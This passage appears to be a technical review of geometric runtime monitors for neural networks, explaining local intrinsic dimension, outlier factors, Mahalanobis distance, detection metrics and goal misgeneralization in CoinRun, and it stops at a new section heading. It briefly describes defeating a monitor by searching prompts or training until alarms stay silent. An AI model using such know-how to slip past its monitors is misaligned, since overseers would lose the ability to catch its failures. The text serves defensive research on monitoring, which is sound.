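# Can the geometry of a model's activations warn of unreliable behaviour while the model runs?

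## What a runtime monitor does and what counts as unreliable behaviour

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that on. The list that one layer produces for one input is an activation. A list of $d$ numbers gives the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space, so we can ask how far apart activations are, whether they cluster and in how many directions they spread. The shape that many activations form together is the model's representation geometry. A language model produces an activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so even a short prompt yields many points.

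A runtime monitor scores each input or output while the model is in use and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The idea is older than neural networks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recounts how monitors in safety-critical engineering check measurable states of a system against rules that experts wrote in advance. A rule about the value of some neuron would be meaningless to a safety engineer, so monitors for neural networks learn from data what normal operation looks like.

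In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Evidence of these can come from a language model's actions, the reasoning it writes before answering, or its activations. OpenAI has so far relied on the actions and the written reasoning. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, which makes it more important to know what activations can reveal.

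### One input, from activation to alarm

The monitor first reads activations from one layer of the model, which its designers choose mostly by experiment. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a layer from the middle of Google's language model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of 80 in the open model Llama-3.3-70B after comparing candidates on held-out data. When there are many tokens, the designers must also decide how to combine their activations. Averaging is the simplest method, but it can hide a signal that is present in only a few tokens of a long text.

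A geometric monitor then computes a score, a single number that compares the new activation with a reference set of activations from inputs that its builders take as normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built their reference set from easy questions on which the model answers in its normal, truthful mode. One of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the new point lies from the mean of the set, scaled by the set's spread in each direction. Another, the local outlier factor, measures how sparse the point's surroundings are compared with those of its neighbours. A third kind of geometric score, local intrinsic dimension, estimates the number of directions in which the data spread around the point.

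How well a monitor works depends partly on which examples are in its reference set. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that an image classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and that these images were clear outliers in a two-dimensional map of the activations. Monitors commonly count such images as normal. Dropping them from the reference data of a simple monitor took little effort and slightly raised the average share of errors it caught, from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision.

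Then the monitor compares the score with a threshold, often a high percentile of the scores from a batch of normal inputs. At the 99th percentile, about one normal input in a hundred will set off the alarm, if the inputs in use resemble the batch. A fixed threshold does not suit every task. A robot's normal scores drift as it moves from reaching to gripping to placing, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use successful runs to compute a separate threshold for each time step.

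Finally, the system has to act on a warning. It may refuse to answer, stop, or defer to a person. For agents that act in an environment, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) suggest in *OOD-RL-Bench* reverting to a safe controller. Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to run a second check. Kramár and colleagues pass prompts that score below a lower threshold, treat those above an upper threshold as attacks, and send only those in between to a language model that reads the text and decides. Consulting that model on 8 percent of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the first-stage monitor or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. The action also determines how many false alarms are acceptable. A false alarm that blocks a user does immediate harm, whereas one that only triggers a second check, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, uses some computation without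 the user noticing.

### What counts as a failure

A monitor's alarm is meant to signal a problem, and there are at least three kinds of problem. The simple video game CoinRun is a good example for telling them apart. An agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way.

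A level with the coin in the middle is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition does not depend on the model, so two agents trained on the same levels have the same OOD inputs, however differently they play. The boundary is also vague outside clear cases like the coin. Guérin and colleagues brightened a classifier's test images step by step, and its accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and 38, but no step clearly marks where the images left the distribution.

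An out-of-model-scope input is one on which this particular model gives a wrong output. Guérin and colleagues write the scope of a model $f$ as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, and everything outside $D_f$ is out of scope. In the game, a wrong output is a run that ends without the coin. This need not coincide with an unusual level. Sometimes the displaced coin lies on the agent's path and the agent picks it up by accident. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, which sounds respectable until one learns that a baseline agent managed 55.50 percent. The trained agent did not seek the coin out. In the other direction, an agent can run into an enemy on a perfectly ordinary level and die there. The input is familiar and the output is wrong.

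A model misgeneralizes when it competently follows a learned rule that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in use. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. By their formal test, an agent misgeneralizes if its path through the new levels earns low reward but is more probable under a policy that pursues some goal than under one that pursues none. The agent that runs past the coin meets this test because it behaves as though its goal were to go right. It learned this behaviour because the training data gave no reason to prefer one rule over the other. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for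 the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

| What happens in the level | Unusual input | Wrong output | Misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, agent reaches it | no | no | not visible |
| Coin at the right-hand end, agent hits an enemy and dies | no | yes | no |
| Coin elsewhere but on the agent's path, agent picks it up | yes | no | not visible |
| Coin elsewhere, agent runs past it to the end | yes | yes | yes |

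The "not visible" entries are a problem for a monitor because the agent follows the run-right rule in those levels too, where it happens to give the right result. A reference set from training levels therefore consists of activations that the wrong rule produced, and closeness to that set is no evidence that the agent is following the intended rule.

Many methods that read activations are called "OOD detection". Dario and colleagues would reserve that term for monitors that look only at the input data. Their reason is that an odd activation may come from an odd input or from a bad interpretation of a normal one, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. They call monitors that read activations out-of-model-scope monitors, and argue that researchers should judge them by the errors they catch.

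### Two numbers for judging a monitor

Each target divides cases into good and bad, and two metrics summarise how well a monitor's score separates them. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 is the share of good cases that the monitor wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95 percent of the bad ones.

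Suppose a monitor scores 20 failures and 100 good outputs. Sixteen of the failures score 9, three score 4 and one scores 1. Of the good outputs, 60 score 2 and 40 score 5. There are 2,000 ways to pair a failure with a good output. The sixteen failures that score 9 score higher than every good output, which accounts for 1,600 pairs. The three that score 4 are higher than only the 60 good outputs that score 2, which adds 180 pairs, and the last failure adds none. The failure therefore scores higher in 1,780 of the 2,000 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. To catch 95 percent of the failures, or 19 out of 20, the threshold has to drop below 4. The 40 good outputs that score 5 then also set off the alarm, so FPR@95 is 40 percent. With the threshold at 8, the same monitor would catch 80 percent of the failures and raise no false alarms.

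A monitor with a good AUROC can still be impractical to use, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor in use has one. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the activations of a model controlling a simulated robot arm. Its AUROC over whole runs was 0.909. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of successful runs, it had caught 19 percent of the failed runs by the halfway point and 64 percent by the end. A warning is less useful after the robot has dropped the object, but AUROC for whole runs does not measure how early a warning comes.

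Researchers use the name FPR@95 for two different quantities. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), it has the meaning given above, the rate of false alarms at a fixed rate of detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), it is the share of bad cases accepted by a threshold that accepts 95 percent of good ones. On the invented scores above, the first quantity is 40 percent and the second is 20 percent.

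### Why use geometry at all

The usual way to get a warning from activations is to train a probe, a small classifier, on labelled activations. Kramár and colleagues labelled prompts as cyberattacks or harmless requests and trained a probe to tell them apart. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on high-stakes and low-stakes conversations written by the language model GPT-4o. Such probes work for the behaviour that their labels describe. Another behaviour needs new labels and usually another probe, so the number of probes can grow large. *GateWatch* (2026) stress-tested its system with 1,000 probes running beside one model.

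Labelled failures are often scarce. Xu and colleagues show a single trained robot policy failing in six ways at the simple task of putting a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed tilted upward, downward or only slightly, or stayed where it was because the robot never picked it up. A list of everything that could go wrong in a kitchen, or in a week of an agent's work on a company's computers, would never be complete. Instead of such a list, a geometric monitor needs examples of normal operation, which are plentiful. Johnston and colleagues stress that this approach makes no assumption about how the abnormal behaviour arises, so in principle it could flag a failure that nobody had thought of.

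Geometric monitors, like probes, also need little extra compute. The model has already computed the activations in its forward pass, the single run from input to output, so the monitor only has to compute the score. McKenzie and colleagues report that this takes about a million times less compute than having a second language model read every conversation. In the robot tests of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the activation monitor took 0.026 milliseconds per reading, while an external video model took 550 milliseconds. A geometric score that searches a large reference set for neighbours needs more compute than a probe, which only multiplies and adds, but it still avoids running a second large model.

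The line between the approaches is not sharp. The probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues learns from labels, but these measure how much of the task remains and are computed from elapsed time in successful runs, so the probe is trained without any failures. The same experiments also tested how much failure labels help. On the same activations, a classifier trained with 300 failed runs reached an AUROC of 0.930, while the density estimator of Xu and colleagues, which learned only from successes and scores how improbable an activation is, reached 0.904. On tasks absent from the fitting data, the classifier reached 0.896 and the density estimator fell to 0.634. A density estimator is similar to a geometric score but not the same, though the drop shows that doing without failure labels may hurt detection on new tasks.

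The case for geometric monitoring rests on five claims, and each of them can be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. One input's geometry can be measured. Clusters and dimensions belong to many points; a single activation has no shape. The monitor has to borrow one from the neighbours in the reference set, and the resulting number has to be stable enough to act on and quick enough to compute while the model runs.

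2. Failures leave a trace in that geometry. They might not. Mittag and colleagues simulated a sensor that reports states from a few steps earlier. Every late reading is a perfectly normal state, so a score that looks only at how unusual the state is has nothing to find. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect something similar when their robot spills coffee beans: the spill takes up so little of the image that the activations may barely change.

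3. The trace marks failure and not mere novelty. A score can rise because the input is new, whether or not the model handles it well. Johnston and colleagues even had to rebuild their test data because detectors could do well by picking up an unfamiliar name in the prompt.

4. The signal holds across domains at a tolerable rate of false alarms. A threshold that suits one kind of text or one robot task may flag half of everything in the next, and people stop responding to a monitor that does that.

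5. The signal survives optimization against it, meaning any search over inputs, weights or designs that rewards a low monitor score. An attacker who tries one prompt after another until the alarm stays silent is running such a search. So is a developer who trains a model with a penalty for every alarm, with no ill intent at all.

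## How local dimension and neighbourhood scores are computed

Most geometric scores compare a new activation with the reference set. Below, $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ are the distances from an activation $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in that set.

### Dimension from the growth of a ball

Doubling the radius of a disc makes its area four times as large, and doubling the radius of a solid ball makes its volume eight times as large. In $m$ dimensions volume grows as $r^m$, so two measurements are enough to recover $m$:

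$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

For the disc this gives $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$.

A set of activations has no volume, but we can count the points within a given distance of $x$. If the data near $x$ spread evenly over an $m$-dimensional surface, that count also grows as $r^m$. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, therefore replace volume with $F(r)$, the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. Widening the radius by a small fraction $\epsilon$ gives the local intrinsic dimension (LID) at distance $r$:

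$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

If $F(r) = c\,r^m$, the right-hand side equals $m$ at every radius. For other distributions it changes with $r$, and the LID of $x$ is the limit of the right-hand side as $r$ shrinks to zero. This limit need not be a whole number.

LID is computed only from distances, so it can exceed the number of directions in which the data spread, although that number is a useful way to picture it. In *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026) draw three sets of points in a plane, with LIDs of 1, 2 and 4 at the centre. Each set has about 120 points inside a starting disc. When the radius grows by 40 percent, the counts should rise to about 168, 235 and 461. The third count grows as it would in four-dimensional space,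 even though the points lie in a plane. Chelly and colleagues therefore also interpret LID as a measure of how poorly distance tells neighbours apart. Where LID is high, many points lie at almost the same distance, and a little noise can change which of them is nearest.

### Estimating LID from a handful of distances

A monitor does not know $F$. It has $k$ distances, and Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, look for the dimension that makes those distances most probable. Close to $x$, under mild conditions, $F$ approaches a power law. A neighbour that lies within some small radius $w$ then lies within $r$ with probability $(r/w)^m$. The log-likelihood of the $k$ distances is

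$$L(m) = k\ln m - k \ln w + (m-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{w}.$$

Its derivative, $k/m + \sum \ln(r_i/w)$, is zero at the best value of $m$. Taking the farthest neighbour's distance $r_k$ as $w$ gives the standard estimate, which is minus one divided by the mean logarithm:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{-k}{\ln(r_1/r_k) + \ln(r_2/r_k) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

Levina and Bickel had earlier reached nearly the same formula by a different derivation in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*. They treat neighbours as arriving at random as a sphere expands around $x$. They divide by $k-1$ because the last term of the sum is always zero, and show that dividing by $k-2$ instead removes the bias in large samples.

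Here is the calculation for two activations with four neighbours each.

| Neighbour distances | Mean distance | $\ln(r_i/r_4)$ | Mean logarithm | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.775 | −0.693, −0.357, −0.105, 0 | −0.289 | 3.5 |
| 0.70, 0.74, 0.80, 0.86 | 0.775 | −0.206, −0.150, −0.072, 0 | −0.107 | 9.3 |

The mean distance is the same for both activations, but their LID estimates differ because the second activation's neighbours all lie near the edge of the ball, as most points do in a high-dimensional one. Ma and colleagues give a similar example with 50 neighbours, comparing a normal point with an adversarial one, an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. Both have a mean neighbour distance of 0.19, but the LID estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one. The four neighbours used in the table are far too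 few in practice, since just dividing by $k-1$ instead of $k$ would change the estimates to 2.6 and 7.0.

The LID estimate can rise as a point moves away from the data, even though it uses only ratios of distances and so doesn't change when every distance is multiplied by ten. Suppose the reference points sit one unit apart on a straight line, ten on each side of the new point. The estimate from all twenty neighbours is 1.3 when the new point is on the line, 5.1 when it is ten units off the line, and 14.9 when it is twenty units off. The data still spread in a single direction, but the estimate rises because the neighbours' distances from the new point become more similar. Strictly speaking, a point with no data arbitrarily close to it has no LID, but the estimator still returns a number.

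A high reading can therefore mean the surroundings are complicated, or the point lies away from simple surroundings. Ma and colleagues expect both to happen with adversarial images. Normal images lie near a surface of low dimension. An attack can change any pixel, so it tends to push the image slightly off that surface, to a place where its neighbours come from several surfaces.

### Distance and local density

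The simplest neighbourhood statistic is the $k$-th-neighbour distance, $d_k(x) = r_k$. A large value means that fewer than $k$ normal examples lie close to $x$. This statistic works badly when normal data form clusters of different tightness. Suppose members of a tight cluster have $d_k = 0.1$ and members of a loose one have $d_k = 1$. A new activation just outside the tight cluster, with $d_k = 0.5$, then looks more normal than every member of the loose cluster.

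The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around $x$ with the density around its neighbours. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, set out the steps. The first is a distance from $x$ to each neighbour $s$ with a floor under it, so that one very close neighbour cannot make the density explode:

$$\mathrm{reach}_k(x \leftarrow s) = \max\{d_k(s),\ \|x - s\|\}.$$

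The local density is the inverse of the mean of these distances over the set $N_k(x)$ of nearest neighbours, and the LOF is the average ratio of the neighbours' densities to that of $x$:

$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s \in N_k(x)} \mathrm{reach}_k(x \leftarrow s)\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s \in N_k(x)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(s)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)}.$$

A value near 1 means that the region around $x$ is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means that it is sparser. A simplified version uses $1/d_k$ as the density. It gives the activation beside the tight cluster a score of about $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and members of the loose cluster about 1, which ranks them correctly.

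Both versions treat a ratio of distances as a ratio of densities, which is correct only in one dimension. In $m$ dimensions density falls as $1/r^m$. If the ball around $x$ has to be 1.2 times as wide as its neighbours' balls, simplified LOF is 1.2 whatever the dimension, while the true density ratio is 1.4 in two dimensions and 6.2 in ten. Anderberg and colleagues correct this by raising each ratio to the LID of the neighbour:

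$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s \in N_k(x)}\left(\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(s)}\right)^{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(s)}.$$

The correction was tested on 480 synthetic datasets with two clusters, one of dimension 8 and the other of a dimension between 2 and 32. All the methods did equally well when the dimensions matched, but the uncorrected scores did worse than the corrected one as the difference grew. The $k$-th-neighbour distance did worst, losing almost 0.01 of AUROC for every dimension of difference, because it tends to flag ordinary points of the higher-dimensional cluster. On 393 real datasets, the correction also helped more where LID varied more, but the correlations were weak, between 0.14 and 0.34.

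Language models produce such uneven data. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) reports an average LID of 9.4 for correct answers to trivia questions and 14.5 for correct answers in conversations about a text. If neighbour distances grow with dimension as they did in the synthetic clusters, a raw distance threshold for a mixture of the two would probably produce more false alarms on the conversations than on the trivia questions.

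### Mahalanobis distance

A Mahalanobis monitor does not search for neighbours. It summarises the reference set in advance by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in every direction, and then computes

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\big(u_i^\top (x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses the sum on the right to analyse the score. The $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are perpendicular to each other, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along $u_i$. The sum divides each squared displacement by the variance along its direction, so a displacement of a given size counts more in directions where the data vary less. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A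 displacement of 5 along the first adds $25/100 = 0.25$ to the sum, while a displacement of 0.5 along the second adds $0.25/0.01 = 25$, a hundred times as much.

Mahalanobis distance divides an activation's deviation from the mean in each direction by the reference set's spread in that direction, so a small deviation counts as large where the spread is small. This makes sense if normal inputs hardly ever move an activation in that direction. In *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), plain distance from the mean separated toxic from safe texts with an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance did so with 0.944. But if the reference set is small and happens to vary too little along some direction, later inputs look extreme there even when they are normal.

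How much of the signal lies in the low-variance directions depends on the model. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score for a range of image models using only some of the directions. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions to come close to their best detection rate, while others needed most of the spectrum. One vision transformer did best using mainly its low-variance directions. Dropping these directions to save memory or reduce noise may therefore do anything from leaving detection unchanged to removing most of the detector's ability.

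The main weakness of the score is that a mean and a covariance describe a single ellipsoid. If the normal data form two distant clusters, an activation in the empty space between them lies close to the overall mean and gets a low score. For image classifiers, the usual remedy is to compute a mean for each class and take the distance to the nearest one. Another variant subtracts the distance to the overall mean, and Janiak and colleagues found that this helped in most settings. A chatbot that answers open questions has no ready list of classes, so its builders would have to find the clusters first.

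### Four scores from neighbour balls

Ganguly and colleagues ask which points fall inside which neighbourhoods. They apply the idea to vectors from three separate text encoders, not to the activations of the model they guard, but the formulas work for any vectors. Let $X$ be a reference set of $m$ vectors $x_i$ and $Y$ a batch of $n$ new inputs. $B_k(z; Z)$ is the smallest ball around $z$ that contains its $k$ nearest neighbours from the set $Z$. For a new input $y$,

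$$\mathrm{precision}(y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,y \in B_k(x_i; X) \text{ for some } i\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\,y \in B_k(x_i; X)\,\big],$$

$$\mathrm{coverage}(y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,x_i \in B_k(y; Y) \text{ for some } i\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{recall}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\,x_i \in B_k(y; Y)\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. Precision and density depend on whether $y$ lies inside balls around reference points, while coverage and recall depend on whether reference points lie inside the ball around $y$. Precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero, so precision and coverage are yes-or-no versions of the two graded scores, density and recall.

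For example, if the reference points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and $k = 1$, the balls around the first three have radius 1. The point at 10 is isolated, so its ball has radius 8 and covers 2 to 18. A new input at 2.5 lies in the balls around 2 and 10, so its precision is 1 and its density is $2/4 = 0.5$. An input at 15 is farther out than any reference point, but the ball around 10 contains it, so its precision is also 1 and its density is 0.25. One stray example in the reference set can therefore make precision useless over a wide region, and density only partly corrects this.

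Coverage and recall have a different problem. The radius of the ball around $y$ comes from the other new inputs, so both scores can change while $y$ stays the same. With $y$ at 2.5, if the only other input in the batch is at 2.7, the radius is 0.2 and the ball contains no reference point, so both scores are 0. If the other input is at 6, the radius is 3.5 and the ball contains the reference points at 0, 1 and 2, so recall is 0.75 and coverage is 1.

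Recall also depends on the size of the batch. Ganguly and colleagues prove that it averages $k/n$ in a batch of $n$ new inputs when they come from the same distribution as the reference set. With $k = 5$, that is 0.05 in a batch of 100 and 0.005 in a batch of 1,000, so a threshold set for one batch size is wrong for another. An input that arrives alone has no ball. A builder could avoid these problems by comparing every input with the same stored batch, so that the score would depend only on that input.

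The theory also shows that precision cannot detect harmful prompts that fall among safe ones, because they do not lower it. If a share $\alpha$ of harmful prompts falls where safe prompts never do, average precision drops to $1 - \alpha$ as the reference set grows. Ganguly and colleagues collect four scores from each of the three encoders, fit a model of how these twelve numbers vary on safe text, and flag inputs whose combination of scores is improbable under that model.

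### The cloud of tokens inside one prompt

All the scores above compare one activation with activations from other inputs. Researchers also use "dimension" to describe the shape of the cloud that a single prompt's token activations form at one layer. That measurement needs no reference set, although setting a threshold for it still requires some normal prompts.

The main estimator in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) fits one dimension to the whole prompt, using the ratio between each token's distances to its fourth and second neighbours. Pooling many tokens reduces the noise but requires a long text. The researchers used 1,024 tokens in their main experiments and consider about 500 the minimum for a reliable estimate, but many messages to a chatbot are much shorter than that.

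The two kinds of dimension can move in opposite directions. Viswanathan and colleagues cut prompts into blocks, some as small as single tokens, and shuffled them. The more they shuffled, the higher the dimension of the token cloud rose in the early and middle layers. Earlier work had found that shuffling lowered the dimension of a collection made up of the last token from each of many prompts. The results are compatible because the first dimension measures how the tokens within a prompt differ from one another, while the second measures how prompts differ from one another. The second may fall because scrambled prompts have less distinct content for their last tokens to encode. A report that bad inputs have "higher intrinsic dimension" is hard to use unless it specifies which dimension was measured.

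Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, examine two more statistics of the token cloud. Stack the activations of $m$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $H$, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ be the eigenvalues of $G = HH^\top$, the table of inner products between tokens. The hidden score and the matrix entropy are

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{1}{m}\ln\det G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\lambda_i, \qquad \mathrm{ME} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \ln q_i, \quad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

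The hidden score is a log-volume. The determinant of $G$ is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the token vectors, so the score is higher when the vectors are long and point in different directions. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the vectors spread across directions. For two token vectors of length 1 at right angles, the hidden score is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. Reducing the angle to 60 degrees lowers them to −0.14 and 0.56. Doubling the length of both vectors raises the hidden score by 1.39 but does not change the entropy.

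Both numbers depend on the length of the text as well as on spread. The largest possible entropy is $\ln m$, so a text can score higher just for being longer. Yeats and colleagues made answers repeat themselves with inconsistent numbers, and found that these answers had higher entropy than correct ones but a lower hidden score, which averages over tokens. Length may explain part of this result. The hidden score is undefined for texts with more tokens than coordinates, because the box is then flat and its volume is zero, which has no logarithm.

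### How far to trust one reading

Amsaleg and colleagues show that the variance of the LID estimate approaches $\mathrm{LID}^2/k$, so its standard error is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{LID}}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The standard error of a local intrinsic dimension (LID) estimate is 22 percent of its value with 20 neighbours, 10 percent with 100 and 4.5 percent with 500. The corresponding 95 percent confidence interval around an estimate of 10 runs from 7.0 to 17.8 with 20 neighbours and from 9.2 to 11.0 with 500. Yin and colleagues found average LIDs of 9.4 for correct and 12.4 for incorrect answers to trivia questions. With 20 neighbours, the standard error of an estimate near 12.4 is 2.8, almost as large as the 3.0 gap between those averages. One such estimate could not reliably tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, even if every correct answer had an LID of exactly 9.4 and every incorrect answer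 12.4.

Using more neighbours reduces this error but requires a larger ball, and the formula assumes that the data inside the ball are evenly spread. Chelly and colleagues call the choice of $k$ a trade-off between locality and stability. In practice, researchers give up a lot of locality. Ma and colleagues used 20 or 30 neighbours out of 100 reference images. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours with datasets of 2,000 answers, and detection kept improving until the neighbours included nearly the whole reference set. A score that works best with almost all the data included probably reflects the overall pattern of distances more than the local dimension.

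A larger reference set would allow smaller balls, but shrinking them takes much more data. The number of points in a ball grows as $r^m$, so halving the radius while keeping $k$ neighbours takes $2^m$ times as much data, or about a thousand times as much at dimension 10 and a million times at dimension 20. The shortage of close neighbours is also one reason the estimates are too low in high dimensions, as Levina and Bickel found. Yin and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 samples. The standard estimator gave 8.6 for a true dimension of 10 and 15.5 for 20.

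This bias can distort a monitor's comparisons between scores because it is not constant. On real activations, Yin and colleagues saw the estimate range from 6 to 30 as they changed the number of neighbours and the size of the reference set. At a fixed $k$, larger reference sets gave lower estimates. In Levina and Bickel's simulations, larger samples instead raised the estimate towards the truth, so behaviour on clean synthetic data is a poor guide to behaviour on activations. Noise also makes the estimate depend on sample size. Levina and Bickel point out that 100 points scattered closely around a line look one-dimensional, while 2,000 such points fill out the space around it. Anyone who adds examples to the reference set should therefore recompute the threshold.

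High dimension causes a problem even before estimation, because distances become similar. For 1,024 independent coordinates with variance 1, the distance from the mean is about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Ganguly and colleagues found that the distances of 10,000 safe texts from their mean closely followed this pattern. Neighbour distances also bunch together as LID rises. The typical neighbour lies at about 90 percent of the distance of the farthest one at an LID of 10, and at 97 percent at an LID of 30. Small disturbances can then change which reference points count as neighbours.

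The results also depend on which layer is used. In the Llama-2 model that Yin and colleagues studied, average LID rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Detection was best one or two layers after the peak, so they use the layer just after it. This rule needs no labels, but a single layer may not suit all subjects. In a 32-layer model, Yeats and colleagues got the best results from the last two layers for multiplication, and mostly from layers near the middle for dates and counting. Ma and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by estimating LID at every layer (26 in one image classifier) and training a small classifier on all the estimates. However, they train it with labelled adversarial examples, so their method needs more than normal data.

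With a language model, the builder must also choose which token's activation to use. Yin and colleagues use the last token of the answer, because its activation can draw on everything before it. In one of their examples, the model wrongly names John Cusack as the star of the Flint films, and the LIDs of its four answer tokens are 7.5, 8.6, 13.3 and 5.1. The LIDs for the three tokens of the correct answer, James Coburn, are 7.9, 10.0 and 4.8. The gap between the two answers at the last token is 0.26, about the size of the standard error with 500 neighbours. A score at the last token is available only once the answer is complete, so the builder can use it to withhold the answer from the user but not to stop the model from writing it.

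Two identical prompts can produce identical activations, so the distance between them is zero, which has no logarithm. If all $k$ distances are equal, the mean logarithm is zero and the estimate requires dividing by zero. Chelly and colleagues remove duplicates and increase $k$ until at least two distances differ.

### Storage and search

A neighbour-based monitor must keep its reference set available while the model runs. With 4,096 coordinates per activation and four bytes per coordinate, 40,000 activations take up about 650 megabytes for one layer. Storing an activation for every token in 40,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 650 gigabytes. A Mahalanobis monitor needs only the mean and the covariance matrix, which take up about 67 megabytes per layer regardless of how many examples were used to compute them.

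Comparing one new activation with 40,000 stored ones takes about 330 million multiplications and additions. A language model with eight billion parameters does roughly 16 billion per token, so searching at one layer for every token adds about 2 percent to the model's computation. Searching at all 32 layers would add about two thirds. LOF also needs each neighbour's density, which depends on that neighbour's own neighbours, but the builder can compute these densities in advance because the reference set does not change.

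Several methods can reduce computing time. Chelly and colleagues suggest approximate search for large sets, which may miss some true neighbours. Ma and colleagues search a random batch of 100 normal images instead of the full training set. This takes very little computation, but the same input gets a different score with each draw. In their tests, batches of 1,000 improved detection. Ganguly and colleagues run their ball scores on the same processor as the language model while it generates text. With a check every 20 tokens, this slowed a workload of 5,000 prompts by less than 6 percent.

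## Predicting which model will generalize is different from flagging which input will fail

Much of the evidence that geometry predicts failure comes from studies that compute one number for each model, then check whether that number tracks performance across models. This helps someone choose a model to deploy. A runtime monitor is used after that choice, to predict which of the chosen model's outputs will be wrong.

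### Models with compressed classes transfer worse

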